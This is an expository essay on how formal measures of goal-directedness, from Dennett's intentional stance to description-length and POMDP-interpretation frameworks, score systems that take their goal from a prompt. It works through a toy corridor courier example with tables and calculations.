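# How formal measures of goal-directedness score systems that take their goal from a prompt

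## What is scored, and what changes when the goal is an input

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour serves some end. A mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese shows a good deal of it, while a falling stone shows little or none, even though it also ends up somewhere. Philosophers and AI researchers have tried to quantify goal-directedness, but they designed most of their measures for systems with a single goal. These measures are a poor fit for a language model that takes instructions, because its goal comes from the prompt. With the same internal parameters, it can plan a holiday for one user and correct a proof for the next.

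A model that takes its goal from a prompt can receive several different scores for goal-directedness, each correct under some measure. Much of the disagreement comes from where the instruction is placed in the formal model, a choice that is easy to make without noticing.

### Attributing a goal

The usual starting point is the intentional strategy, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in *True Believers* (1981). To predict a system, an observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. On Dennett's view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

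An observer has good reason to attribute a goal to a system only to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Dennett raises the worry that this would let us attribute goals to everything, and gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would not move, and the lectern does not move. But everyone in the room already knew that it would do nothing, and the belief and desire were chosen to fit that behaviour, so attributing them to the lectern does not help anyone predict what it will do.

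This makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this to AI safety and recommends asking how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, instead of debating whether it is one.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each input. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome and represents a hypothesised goal of the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses both to make Dennett's criterion computable. A decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming that it optimises that function. In the paper's running example, a mouse is at the centre of a grid, and the cheese is equally likely to be to the left or to the right. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves towards it or away from it.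 The analyst must also choose the target variables, which are the variables the utility function may depend on. The mouse example has one target variable, whether the mouse gets the cheese.

### Objectives that arrive as inputs

Machines took their goals from outside long before language models existed. A thermostat that held a room at 22 degrees yesterday will hold it at 19 today if someone turns the dial. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy described a thermostat in two ways. It could have the goal that the room should be OK, along with beliefs such as "the room is too cold", or it could have one belief about what the temperature should be and another about what it is. He judged it "not clear which is better". The first description leaves the setting implicit in the word "OK", while the second treats it as something the thermostat has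 a belief about, and the same choice arises in describing a system that takes its goal from a prompt.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) treat the thermostat as a borderline case between goal-seeking and mere reaction. They describe it in two ways, and both descriptions mention its setting, which they call "the command", as something that can vary.

The modern version is goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding it, ordinarily with one reward function throughout training. In the goal-conditioned case, the policy receives a goal along with its observation, and the reward depends on that goal. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) writes such a policy as π(a | o, g), the probability of action a given observation o and goal g, and traces the idea to Kaelbling (1993).

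In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained robot-arm policies that took a goal as an input. The goal was a target position for a box or a puck. Each episode began with a sampled starting state and goal, and the goal stayed fixed until the episode ended. The policy lost one point for every step that left the object away from its target.

Training worked because the algorithm relabelled failed attempts. When the arm missed, the algorithm stored the episode again with the original target replaced by the place where the object had ended up, so the attempt counted as a success at a different goal. This was possible because the goal influences the arm's actions but not the physics of the table. It also means that a record of movements does not settle which goal the system was pursuing unless the goal it received is recorded too.

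A single trained policy may cover many goals or only one. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced functions that estimate long-term reward for any pair of state and goal, and generalise over both. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a collection of separate single-goal policies also fits the formalism, provided that something retrieves the right policy for each goal. Seen from outside, such a collection can have the same policy as a learner that generalises over goals.

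There is also a mathematical result here that bears directly on where the instruction belongs. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) turns a problem with many goals into an ordinary problem with one reward function. Attach the goal g to the state s, so that the new state is the pair (s, g). Let s change as before while g stays put. Then define a reward on the pairs:

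R\*((s, g), a, (s′, g)) = R((s, a, s′), g)

Here a is the action and s′ is the next state. An optimal policy for the enlarged problem is also optimal for the original one, so existing training algorithms apply unchanged. The number of goals therefore depends on how the problem is written. For example, "reach the target given in the input" is one fixed goal in the enlarged problem but a different goal on each occasion in the original.

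Training also requires choosing how often each goal comes up. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) and *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both define the objective as expected reward averaged over goals from a stated distribution. A policy that does well under one distribution may do badly under another.

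An instructed language model is a looser member of this family. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, prompts a language model to reason and act in a grid world and assesses its actions against a candidate goal. Such a model receives no separate goal variable g with a reward function behind it. The prompt is its whole input text, and the instruction that names a goal sits among background, rules and examples, so an analyst has to decide which words specify the goal. With that caveat, the robot arm, the thermostat and the language model are all prompt-conditioned systems, meaning that an input, the prompt, sets the system's objective while its internal parameters stay fixed.

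### The courier

In a small example, a courier stands in the middle of a corridor. It reads one word, "left" or "right", moves one step to that side, and stops. The word is the whole prompt, so the prompt and the instruction are the same. The example and its arithmetic are original to this reference.

There are three couriers: a follower that does what the instruction says, a fixed mover that always goes left, and a contrarian that does the opposite of the instruction. π_g denotes a courier's policy under instruction g. For the follower, π_left always steps left and π_right always steps right. For the fixed mover, π_left and π_right are the same policy.

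All three can reach either side without fail, which removes a difficulty present in real evaluations. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes, an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal.

### Three places for the prompt

Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" that takes inputs and returns outputs. Identifying the system is the hard part for a model with a prompt, because the prompt can count as part of the system, as an ordinary observation, or as part of the goal.

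If the word the courier has read counts as part of the system, then the follower with "left" and the follower with "right" are two different systems. Each goes the same way every time, and each has a goal as plain as the fixed mover's. The follower with "left" behaves identically to the fixed mover. A company that sells a model with permanent instructions may well want this reading, since it describes the product. But this reading can't provide a score for the follower itself, because each new word makes a new system.

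Suppose instead that the prompt is treated as an ordinary observation. The word is then a fact about the courier's surroundings, like the position of the cheese for the mouse, and the hypothesized goals concern only where the courier ends up. This gives a fixed-goal score, which is calculated for one utility function over outcomes that stays the same whatever the prompt says. If each instruction comes up once, "it wants to be on the left" predicts the follower correctly half the time, and so does "it wants to be on the right", so neither does better than chance.

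The prompt can instead be treated as part of the goal. The courier still reads the word, but the hypothesized utility function may now refer to it. The natural candidate is the instruction-match utility, which is high when the outcome satisfies the instruction. MacDermott and colleagues recommend this treatment for what they call goal-conditional agents, which take an instruction as part of their input, because one can fully appreciate their goal-directedness only by including the instruction among the target variables. The enlarged reward function R\* has the same structure.

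| Courier | Told "left" | Told "right" | Correct predictions from "it wants to be on the left" | Correct predictions from "it wants the instruction carried out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | goes left | goes right | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Fixed mover | goes left | goes left | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Contrarian | goes right | goes left | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The follower's score rises from chance to perfect between the last two columns, although the follower itself has not changed. The contrarian's score of zero does not mean that it has no goal, because a hypothesis that is always wrong is very informative, since its reverse is always right.

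The difference between an observation and a part of the goal is slight. A mouse that goes left when the cheese is on the left, and right when it is on the right, has exactly the same table of behaviour as the follower. People readily give the mouse a single goal because they can describe the outcome, reaching the cheese, without mentioning what the mouse observed. The follower has no such outcome, since its two journeys have in common only that each matches the word.

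Letting the goal refer to the instruction also brings back the lectern problem. With two words and two sides, there are four couriers that never act at random (the fourth always goes right). Each maximises some utility function over word and side together, so an analyst who chooses the function after seeing the behaviour can find a goal that each one pursues perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that any measure needs a way to avoid the trivial result that every policy maximises a utility function fitted to that policy alone.

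Once an analyst has stated where the prompt goes in the model, the hypothesis and how often each instruction comes up, anyone can work out the entries in the table by counting. Dennett similarly held that an observer is free to adopt his strategy or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) comes close to treating the whole enterprise as arbitrary. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score indicates only the fit between a formal model and the system it models. The courier example partly supports this argument, because the placement of the prompt is part of the model. The objection therefore applies to scores that people report without saying where they put the prompt.

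### No goal, or any goal it is given

Some people argue that fears about machines that pursue goals do not apply to language models, because a language model is a tool with no goals of its own. MacDermott and colleagues link many concerns about harm from AI to goal-directedness, and report that some prominent researchers have called for explicitly non-agentic systems. Anyone checking whether a given model qualifies will need a measure of goal-directedness, and will hope for a low score.

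Another courier ignores the word and tosses a coin. On average, "it wants to be on the left" predicts the coin-tosser half the time, the same as for the follower, so a fixed-goal score gives the two the same score. Yet anyone can send the follower to the left every time by saying so, while instructions have no effect on the coin-tosser. If something on the left should stay undisturbed, this difference is most of what matters. The tool argument needs a measure that separates "no goal" from "any goal it is given", and the fixed-goal score does not.

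The fixed-goal score does help with a different problem, detecting goals that might otherwise go unnoticed. Rajcic and Søgaard describe monitoring such goals as a key aim of alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The courier of concern here is the fixed mover, which goes left whatever anyone tells it, and the score identifies it immediately.

Four kinds of measure are available. Intentional-stance measures test whether one can interpret a system's internal states as beliefs, and its actions as sensible means to a goal given those beliefs. Description-length measures compare how long it takes to describe a system by its goal with how long it takes to describe it directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Maximum-entropy measures score how much better than chance a supposed utility function predicts the policy, with as few other assumptions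 as possible about how the system behaves. Causal measures track how the system's behaviour changes when someone intervenes on its circumstances.

Each measure has to place the prompt somewhere in its formal setup, and there are three ways to repair a measure that puts it in an unhelpful place. The first is to ask what holds for every possible prompt. The second is to fix a distribution of prompts and take an average, as the trainers of goal-conditioned policies already do. The third is to stop asking for a single score and define conditional goal-directedness as a separate property, the degree to which a system that is given an instruction pursues the goal named in it.

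## Attributing goals and beliefs to a system that reads its goal

Dennett's criterion for attributing a goal to a system is whether doing so helps predict its behavior. Some later authors have formalized his idea differently, by checking whether an observer could consistently treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and a goal. This test gives a yes or no instead of a score, and a prompt-conditioned system tends to pass it for several goals at once.

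### Machines that solve a decision problem

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer knows how the system works inside, which they admit is a strong assumption. Their system is a stochastic Moore machine. It has an internal state m, and an input i moves it to a new state m′ with probability μ(m′ | i, m). Its output ω(m) depends only on m.

The observer then looks for a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) that the machine solves, a problem in which an agent acts in a world whose state it cannot see. A POMDP consists of hidden states h, actions a, sensor values s, a reward r(h, a), and a rule κ(h′, s | h, a) that gives the probability of the next hidden state and sensor value. The aim is to maximise expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

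Since the agent cannot see h, it works with a belief b, which gives each hidden state a probability. After action a and sensor value s, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief:

b′(h′) = Σ_h κ(h′, s | h, a) b(h) / Σ_h Σ_h″ κ(h″, s | h, a) b(h)

The best action depends only on the current belief, so an optimal policy can be written π\*(b).

To connect the machine to the problem, the observer chooses an interpretation map ψ, which assigns a belief to each internal state. The machine counts as solving the POMDP if two conditions hold:

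- Whenever an input moves the machine from m to m′, the belief ψ(m′) is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from ψ(m).
- In every internal state the machine takes the best action for the belief assigned to that state, so ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m)).

Biehl and Virgo give an example of such a machine, based on a problem from Sondik (1978). The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other otherwise.

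The machine never observes a reward, and neither the reward nor the hidden states need to exist physically. The beliefs attributed to the machine must be consistent, but it can pass even if they are entirely wrong about the world.

### New goal or new information

Biehl and Virgo's definition applies directly to the follower, although they do not discuss instructions. Because a Moore machine's output depends only on its internal state, the follower has to read the word before it can act on it. Four internal states are enough. The follower starts in "ready", where it waits. The word "left" moves it to state L, where it steps left, and "right" moves it to state R, where it steps right. It then enters "done" and waits there permanently, whatever inputs follow.

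The follower can be interpreted as getting a new goal from the word, so that it wants the left side after "left" and the right side after "right". People usually talk about instructed systems this way, but it does not fit the definition as it stands, because a POMDP has one reward function and the follower's action has to be optimal in every internal state. In state R the follower steps right, which is a mistake if only stepping left is rewarded. To use this interpretation, the observer has to begin after the word has arrived and split the follower into two smaller machines, one with states L and "done" and the other with states R and "done". Each machine solves a simple problem in which nothing important is hidden.

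Alternatively, the follower's goal is always to do what is asked, and it uses the word only to learn what that is. In this interpretation, one side of the corridor is correct, and the hidden state determines which. Before the word arrives, the courier believes with probability p that the left side is correct. The word names the correct side with probability q. Stepping to the correct side on the one move after the word gives a reward of 1. Any other step, at any time, gives −1, and waiting gives 0.

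When p = 0.5, Bayes' rule gives probability q that the left side is the rewarded one after the word "left". Stepping left then earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, stepping right earns 1 − 2q, and waiting earns 0. If q is above one half, stepping left is best, and by the same calculation stepping right is best after "right". Before the word and after the move, any step earns −1, so waiting is best. Both of Biehl and Virgo's conditions hold, and the follower, with all four of its states, solves a single problem with one reward function.

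| Word | If the word sets a new goal | If the word is information (q = 0.9) | Move under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | Only stepping left earns a reward | Left pays with probability 0.9, so stepping left earns 0.8 on average | Left |
| "right" | Only stepping right earns a reward | Right pays with probability 0.9, so stepping right earns 0.8 on average | Right |

The behaviour does not show how much the follower trusts the word, because any q above 0.5 produces the same moves. If q = 1, the rewarded side is always the side that was asked for, and the goal is literal obedience. If q is between 0.5 and 1, the goal is closer to giving people what they want, and their words are fallible evidence of it.

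Work on robots that assist people often treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. In the model of *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a person knows which outcomes are rewarding and the robot does not. At each step, the person gives an order and the robot then chooses its own action. A robot that always follows the order is "blindly obedient", but other policies are possible. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024) applies a similar model to ordinary language and uses the person's earlier actions to interpret ambiguous instructions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human is also the only one who knows the objective, and the robot learns about it from what the human does.

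The two interpretations can predict different moves when the courier hears several words. Suppose the same side pays all day, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, and the courier makes a trip after each of the words "left", "left" and "right". If each word sets a new goal, the courier goes right on its third trip. If the words are evidence about one fixed fact, it still gives the left side a probability of 0.9 and goes left. So a courier that obeys every word is not treating the words as evidence about a side that stays fixed. But the information interpretation fits again if the observer supposes that the paying side changes at random before each word. Interventions on the courier's circumstances can distinguish some ways of wanting to obey, but an observer can't tell from a list of words and moves whether each word brought a new goal or new information.

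### When only the behaviour is visible

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a system as a transducer, without referring to internal states. A transducer produces an output, possibly at random, then receives an input and turns into another transducer, so its later behaviour may depend on both the output and the input. A policy is a transducer that receives sensor values and produces actions.

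A second transducer, the teleo-environment, represents the goals and beliefs attributed to the system. It receives the system's actions and, at each step, returns a sensor value and a signal that is either success (⊤) or nothing (⊥). The system never observes this signal. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to achieve success at least once.

If a system's policy π is optimal for a teleo-environment ε, an observer may attribute ε to the system as its normative-epistemic state. This state combines what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings with what it is supposedly trying to achieve, and the two can't easily be separated.

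For the follower, this removes much of the difference between a new goal and new information. Under the information interpretation with q = 1, the follower succeeds if and only if it steps to the side named. Once it has heard "left", the remaining teleo-environment is one in which stepping left brings success and stepping right does not. An observer who thinks the word gave the follower a new goal would attribute the same teleo-environment, so from then on the formalism does not record whether a belief or a desire changed. If q is below 1, the two interpretations give different teleo-environments, but the follower is optimal for both.

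The authors also work out how an attributed state should change as the system acts and observes. They call their rule value-laden filtering, where "filtering" means updating beliefs step by step as evidence arrives. Write π • (s, a) for what the policy turns into after sensor value s and action a, and use the same notation for the environment. The theorem, which the authors prove in their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), is:

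If π is optimal for ε, then π • (s, a) is optimal for ε • (a, (s, ⊥)).

The update uses the action and the sensor value, as Bayes' rule would, but it also assumes that success did not occur on that step (⊥), even if it did.

An example from McGregor and colleagues, adapted here to the corridor, shows why. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the delivery has already succeeded without the courier knowing, and a second success would require a step to the left. In the tenth case the delivery has not succeeded, and a first success requires a step to the right. The courier cannot observe which case it is in. Ordinary updating gives a 0.9 probability that a step to the left will bring success, which favours going left. But a second success is worth nothing, so the courier should go right. It then succeeds at least once in every case, whereas going left would leave it with no success in one case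 out of ten. The courier will choose correctly if it assumes that success has not yet occurred.

The follower cannot succeed before it moves, so value-laden filtering and ordinary Bayesian updating agree in its case. McGregor and colleagues also show that an observer can always recover ordinary updating by attributing a modified teleo-environment in which success happens at most once. How a system's beliefs appear to update therefore also depends partly on the observer's choice.

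### Are these attributions too cheap?

The lectern problem arises again here, because nearly anything qualifies. The corridor example shows this even if we keep the reward from the information interpretation and change only p, the initial belief that going left is rewarded, and q, the trust in the word.

| Courier | p | q | Belief that left pays after "left" | Belief that left pays after "right" | Moves |
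|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Left, right |
| Fixed mover | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.86 | Left, left |
| Contrarian | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Right, left |

An observer who is free to choose which beliefs to attribute can explain all three couriers with the same goal of reaching the side that pays. On this account, the fixed mover was nearly sure of the answer before anyone spoke, and the contrarian thinks the word is usually wrong.

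Biehl and Virgo's conditions do exclude some machines, because they also constrain internal states. If the fixed mover discards the word and enters the same state whichever word it receives, that state cannot stand for both 0.93 and 0.86. The observer then has to change the interpretation, for example by setting q to 0.5, so that the word carries no information. The coin-tossing courier cannot meet the conditions at all if it tosses the coin as it changes state. The same word can then lead it to a state where it steps left or to one where it steps right. Bayes' rule requires the same belief in both states, but the definition allows only one action for each belief.

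McGregor and colleagues' framework is more permissive. Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, because all policies do equally badly in one where success never occurs. They therefore consider a stricter condition, that the policy be uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, and prove that a policy meets it if and only if it is deterministic.

Their proof constructs a testing environment around a policy. At each step the environment returns a random sensor value and gives success with probability 3/4, as long as the system has behaved exactly as that policy would. After the first deviation, it never gives success again. If the environment is built around the follower and uses the two words as sensor values, the follower is certain to succeed eventually. The fixed mover deviates only when it receives "right", and it then fails only if neither its initial wait nor its move coincides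 with a success, so its overall probability of failure is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32. The contrarian always deviates and fails with probability 1/16. But an environment built around the contrarian makes the contrarian the only optimal policy, so unique optimality distinguishes the follower from the coin-tosser but not from the contrarian.

McGregor and colleagues describe this as a kind of "no-go theorem" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They accept that many attributions are possible and regard this as a strength, because observers choose whether and how to take the intentional stance. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend a similar position in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove that an observer can attribute beliefs to any system that keeps itself or its surroundings within some desired range, although the attributed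 model may be trivial. Different observers may attribute different beliefs and norms to the same system, but the patterns in its behaviour that make an attribution possible are real.

This is a good answer to the charge that the attributions are arbitrary, but McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure goal-directedness. Their framework cannot rank attributions, and they doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real system by a belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail. They suspect that the solution lies in bounded rationality, where a policy only has to be the best of those the system's memory or other resources allow.

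Memory limits change the results. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver with no memory has to take the second of many identical exits. The only optimal memoryless policy is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. The state attributed to this policy does not update by value-laden filtering. But a memory limit would not separate the follower from the contrarian, because both need four internal states as Moore machines. The fixed mover needs only three.

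An observer can separate the follower from the other systems by fixing the goal and the beliefs before looking at the behaviour. If the observer commits in advance to the paying-side problem with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the follower passes, and the fixed mover, the contrarian and the coin-tosser all fail.

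## Comparing description lengths with and without a goal

An observer who fixes the goal before looking at the behaviour still has to choose one. One solution is to list many candidate goals and weight each one in advance, so that a longer list is penalized. The observer then lists descriptions that mention no goal, and checks which list gives the shorter account of what the system did.

### Why a probability is a code length

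Suppose someone wants to send a record of the courier's moves as a string of 0s and 1s, using a code agreed beforehand. Only a few records can have short strings, because there are only two strings of one bit, four of two bits and eight of three bits. Similarly, only a few records can have a high probability. At most two can have a probability of one half or more, and at most four can have a probability of one quarter or more.

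Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* explains that every probability distribution P has a matching code, which writes each record D in −log₂ P(D) bits, apart from rounding, and that every code has a matching distribution. A record with probability 1/8 takes three bits, and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten.

A hypothesis that makes the record probable therefore makes it short to write down. The full description also includes the hypothesis, so its length is L(H) + L(D | H), the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data given the hypothesis. Specifying one goal out of three equally weighted candidates takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6.

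This added length helps with the lectern problem. After seeing the data, anyone can design a code that writes them as a single "1", just as an analyst can invent a goal to fit any behaviour. Fixing the code in advance prevents this. Grünwald calculates that such a code has less than a one in a million chance of shortening a series of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits.

### Agents and devices

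Orseau and colleagues use this idea to compare two ways of describing a system. A device is a direct mapping from the history of inputs and outputs to a probability for each next output. An agent has a utility function u, and its outputs are whatever a nearly optimal planner would choose for u in the given environment. The authors take a weighted average, or mixture, over all the devices they consider, and another over all the agents:

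M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u π_u(y | x)

Here x is the sequence of inputs, y is the sequence of outputs, and the weights in each mixture add up to 1. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) shows that a mixture needs at most −log₂ w more bits than its best member, where w is that member's weight.

If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives:

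P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

The odds that the system is an agent double for each bit the agent description is shorter. A one-bit difference gives a probability of two thirds, and a ten-bit difference gives more than 99.9 percent.

The planner is allowed to make mistakes. It picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the remaining actions at random, and the authors average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. (MacDermott and colleagues derive a different model of imperfect behaviour from the principle of maximum entropy.) If there are A possible actions and exactly one is best at each step, a system that takes the best action k times out of T has likelihood

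π_u = (1/(A − 1))^(T−k) × 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T.

Three informal examples illustrate the comparison. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path, so Newton's laws give the shorter description. AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive, playing Go without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would have to list a huge number of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat borderline because "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" and "make sure the temperature is close to the command" are about equally simple. Other authors have disagreed about whether thermostats are agents, which is unsurprising on this measure.

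### Six paths through a grid

The measure was tested on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The paths were chosen by hand, so the only question was how an observer should describe each one. The candidate agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. A device's next move could depend on the kind of cell in front and the previous move, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules.

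The table shows their results, converted from natural-log units into bits.

| Path | Device description | Agent description |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall in front | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Heading for one balloon, then for the green one | 93.0 | 132.9 |
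| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The clumsy path to the blue balloon still counts as the path of an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. A simple reactive rule describes the wall-following path so well that adding a goal of avoiding walls does not improve the description.

The probability shows only which of the two descriptions is shorter, and both may be poor. The random path has a 0.92 probability of being a device, yet both of its descriptions are longer than the 200 bits needed to write out 100 moves in four directions with no hypothesis.

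### Ten trips along the corridor

Orseau and colleagues' formulas apply directly to the courier, although they do not discuss systems that receive instructions. Suppose the follower makes ten trips, five after "left" and five after "right". Each trip is one time step, and the word is the input.

The device is a table with one row for each word. The estimator starts by treating both moves in each row as equally likely and raises the probability of a move each time it occurs. Over the five trips in one row, it gives the follower's actual moves probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which multiply to 1/6. The two rows together have a probability of 1/36, which corresponds to a description length of 5.2 bits.

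If the only candidate goals are "go left" and "go right", the follower takes the best action for each goal five times out of ten. Each goal then has likelihood 1/(11 × 252) = 1/2772, and so does their average. That is 11.4 bits, more than the ten bits needed to list the moves. The probability that the follower is an agent is

(1/2772) / (1/2772 + 1/36) ≈ 1.3 percent

The instruction-match utility can be added as a third goal, with the same weight as the other two. The follower satisfies it ten times out of ten, which has likelihood 1/11. The agent mixture then rises to (1/3)(1/2772 + 1/2772 + 1/11), or about 1/32.7, and the probability of agency rises to about 52 percent.

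| Courier | Device table (bits) | Probability of agency, two fixed goals | Probability of agency, instruction-match utility added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 5.2 | 1.3% | 52% |
| Fixed mover | 5.2 | 77% | 69% |
| Contrarian | 5.2 | 1.3% | 52% |
| Coin-tosser, in one run | 11.8 | 61% | 60% |

The contrarian gets the same scores as the follower because ε can be as high as 1. An agent that wants the instruction carried out but always errs behaves just like the contrarian, and under the measure, this is a good explanation of the contrarian's behavior. To tell which of the two is in the corridor, an analyst would have to restrict ε to values below one half.

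The coin-tosser's row is for a run in which it went left on three of the five trips after each word. It scores well above the follower when only fixed goals are available, which is the wrong order for measuring whether a system can be directed. Neither description of its moves is shorter than a plain list. It scores above one half only because the table has two rows to estimate from ten trips, while each goal has a single error rate.

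The same difference accounts for the follower's 52 percent. With 50 trips per word instead of five, the figure rises to about 90 percent, although the follower behaves the same way. The agent description uses bits only once to establish that the follower rarely errs, while the table has to do so separately for each word.

### Ten places, and a device that copies

The difference grows with the number of instructions. Suppose the courier can go to any of ten places, has one instruction for each, and follows each instruction twice. In each row of the table, the first trip has probability 1/10 and the second 2/11, so each row has probability 1/55. The ten rows have probability (1/55)¹⁰, which takes 57.8 bits to encode.

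Adding the instruction-match utility to the goals for the ten places gives eleven candidate goals, all with equal weight. The follower satisfies the instruction-match utility on all 20 trips, so the trips have likelihood 1/21 under that goal. The other goals contribute almost nothing, so the mixture likelihood is about 1/(11 × 21) = 1/231, or 7.9 bits. The odds in favour of agency are then about 10¹⁵ to 1. Without the instruction-match utility, the probability of agency would be about 0.04 percent.

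The evidence that the follower has a goal looks overwhelming only because the alternative was a table that treats the ten instructions as unrelated. A much simpler device goes to whichever place the input names. If this copying device has the same kind of error rate, its likelihood is also 1/21. If its weight among the devices is 1/11, the same as the instruction-match utility has among the goals, the odds return to even. If its weight is 1/2, the probability of agency falls to about 15 percent.

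The follower in the corridor is therefore another borderline case like the thermostat. The descriptions "copy the word into the move" and "bring about what the word names" are almost equally short, because in the corridor the action and the outcome are practically the same. The copying rule is also a reasonable device to include, since software such as a program interpreter does what its input specifies and nobody takes it for an agent.

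In a maze, copying the word would no longer produce the right moves, because the route to the named room depends on where the walls are. A device would have to list the routes or contain something that works them out, while the goal would be as short as before. Describing the system by its goal would therefore have the same kind of advantage as it had for the path to the magenta balloon. A language model told to fix a bug is closer to the maze than to the corridor, but its agent likelihood is hard to compute because that requires knowing the best action for every candidate goal. In the grid, Orseau and colleagues could solve the planning problem for all four balloons.

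The copying device supports McGregor and colleagues' doubts about recognising agents by their behaviour, at least for simple systems. Adding one rule to the class of devices removed odds of 10¹⁵ to 1, and the behaviour doesn't show whether that rule belongs in the class.

### When the goal changes during the record

The path that heads for one balloon and then for the green one looks purposeful to a person, but no single goal explains it well. Orseau and colleagues handle such cases with a switching prior, a mixture over sequences of goals that they take from Veness and colleagues. At step t, the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and draws again from the list with probability 1/(t + 1).

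Allowing goal changes adds at most log₂(t + 1) bits to the description of a system that never changes its goal. Each change adds about log₂(t + 1) bits to record when it happened, plus the bits needed to name the new goal. On the two-balloon path, the agent description shrinks from 132.9 bits to 43.7, well below the 93.0 bits of the device description. A system can therefore change its goal and still count as an agent, provided that it does so rarely.

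Each new instruction to a prompt-conditioned system could count as a change of goal, but how well this approach works depends on how often the instructions change. With two fixed goals and no errors, the switching prior describes the follower's trips in 6.0 bits if the instructions are "left" five times and then "right" five times, which is close to the table's 5.2. If the two words alternate, the description takes 31.8 bits, while the table still takes 5.2. Allowing for errors helps only a little, because the agent mixture still gives the alternating trips a likelihood of at most 1/1024, which keeps the probability of agency below 3.4 percent.

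Veness and colleagues prove that, with N models, n steps and m switches, a mixture with this kind of decaying switch rate needs at most (m + 1)(log₂ N + log₂ n) more bits than the best sequence of models. If 100 prompts each name a different one of 1,000 possible goals, and each is answered in a single step, this bound is about 1,660 bits.

Most of this added description length is unnecessary. Every change of goal is stated in the prompt, but the switching prior doesn't use the prompt, so it encodes each change as if it were unpredictable. The instruction-match utility does use the prompt, and adds to the description length only once. The switching prior is better suited to a system that takes hundreds of actions on each instruction, because such a system changes goals rarely compared with how often it acts.

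### When every program is allowed

The results so far depend on which devices and goals are on the lists. The most general choice is to list every program. Ray Solomonoff's prior gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. Orseau and colleagues suggest this prior for both devices and utility functions.

With every program on the list, the advantage of having a goal can't exceed a fixed limit. Let c be the length of a program that takes any utility function and works out the agent's behaviour from it. Joining this program to a utility function of ℓ bits gives a device of about ℓ + c bits that behaves exactly as the agent does. So for any record,

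M_d(y | x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_g(y | x)

The agent description can be at most c bits shorter than the device description. Orseau and colleagues call the added program an "interpreter" for agents.

Under Solomonoff's prior, the evidence that an instruction-following system is an agent therefore stops growing, whereas under the ten-place table it grew with every new instruction. A single program can read each instruction and plan for it, and the program's length counts only once however many instructions follow.

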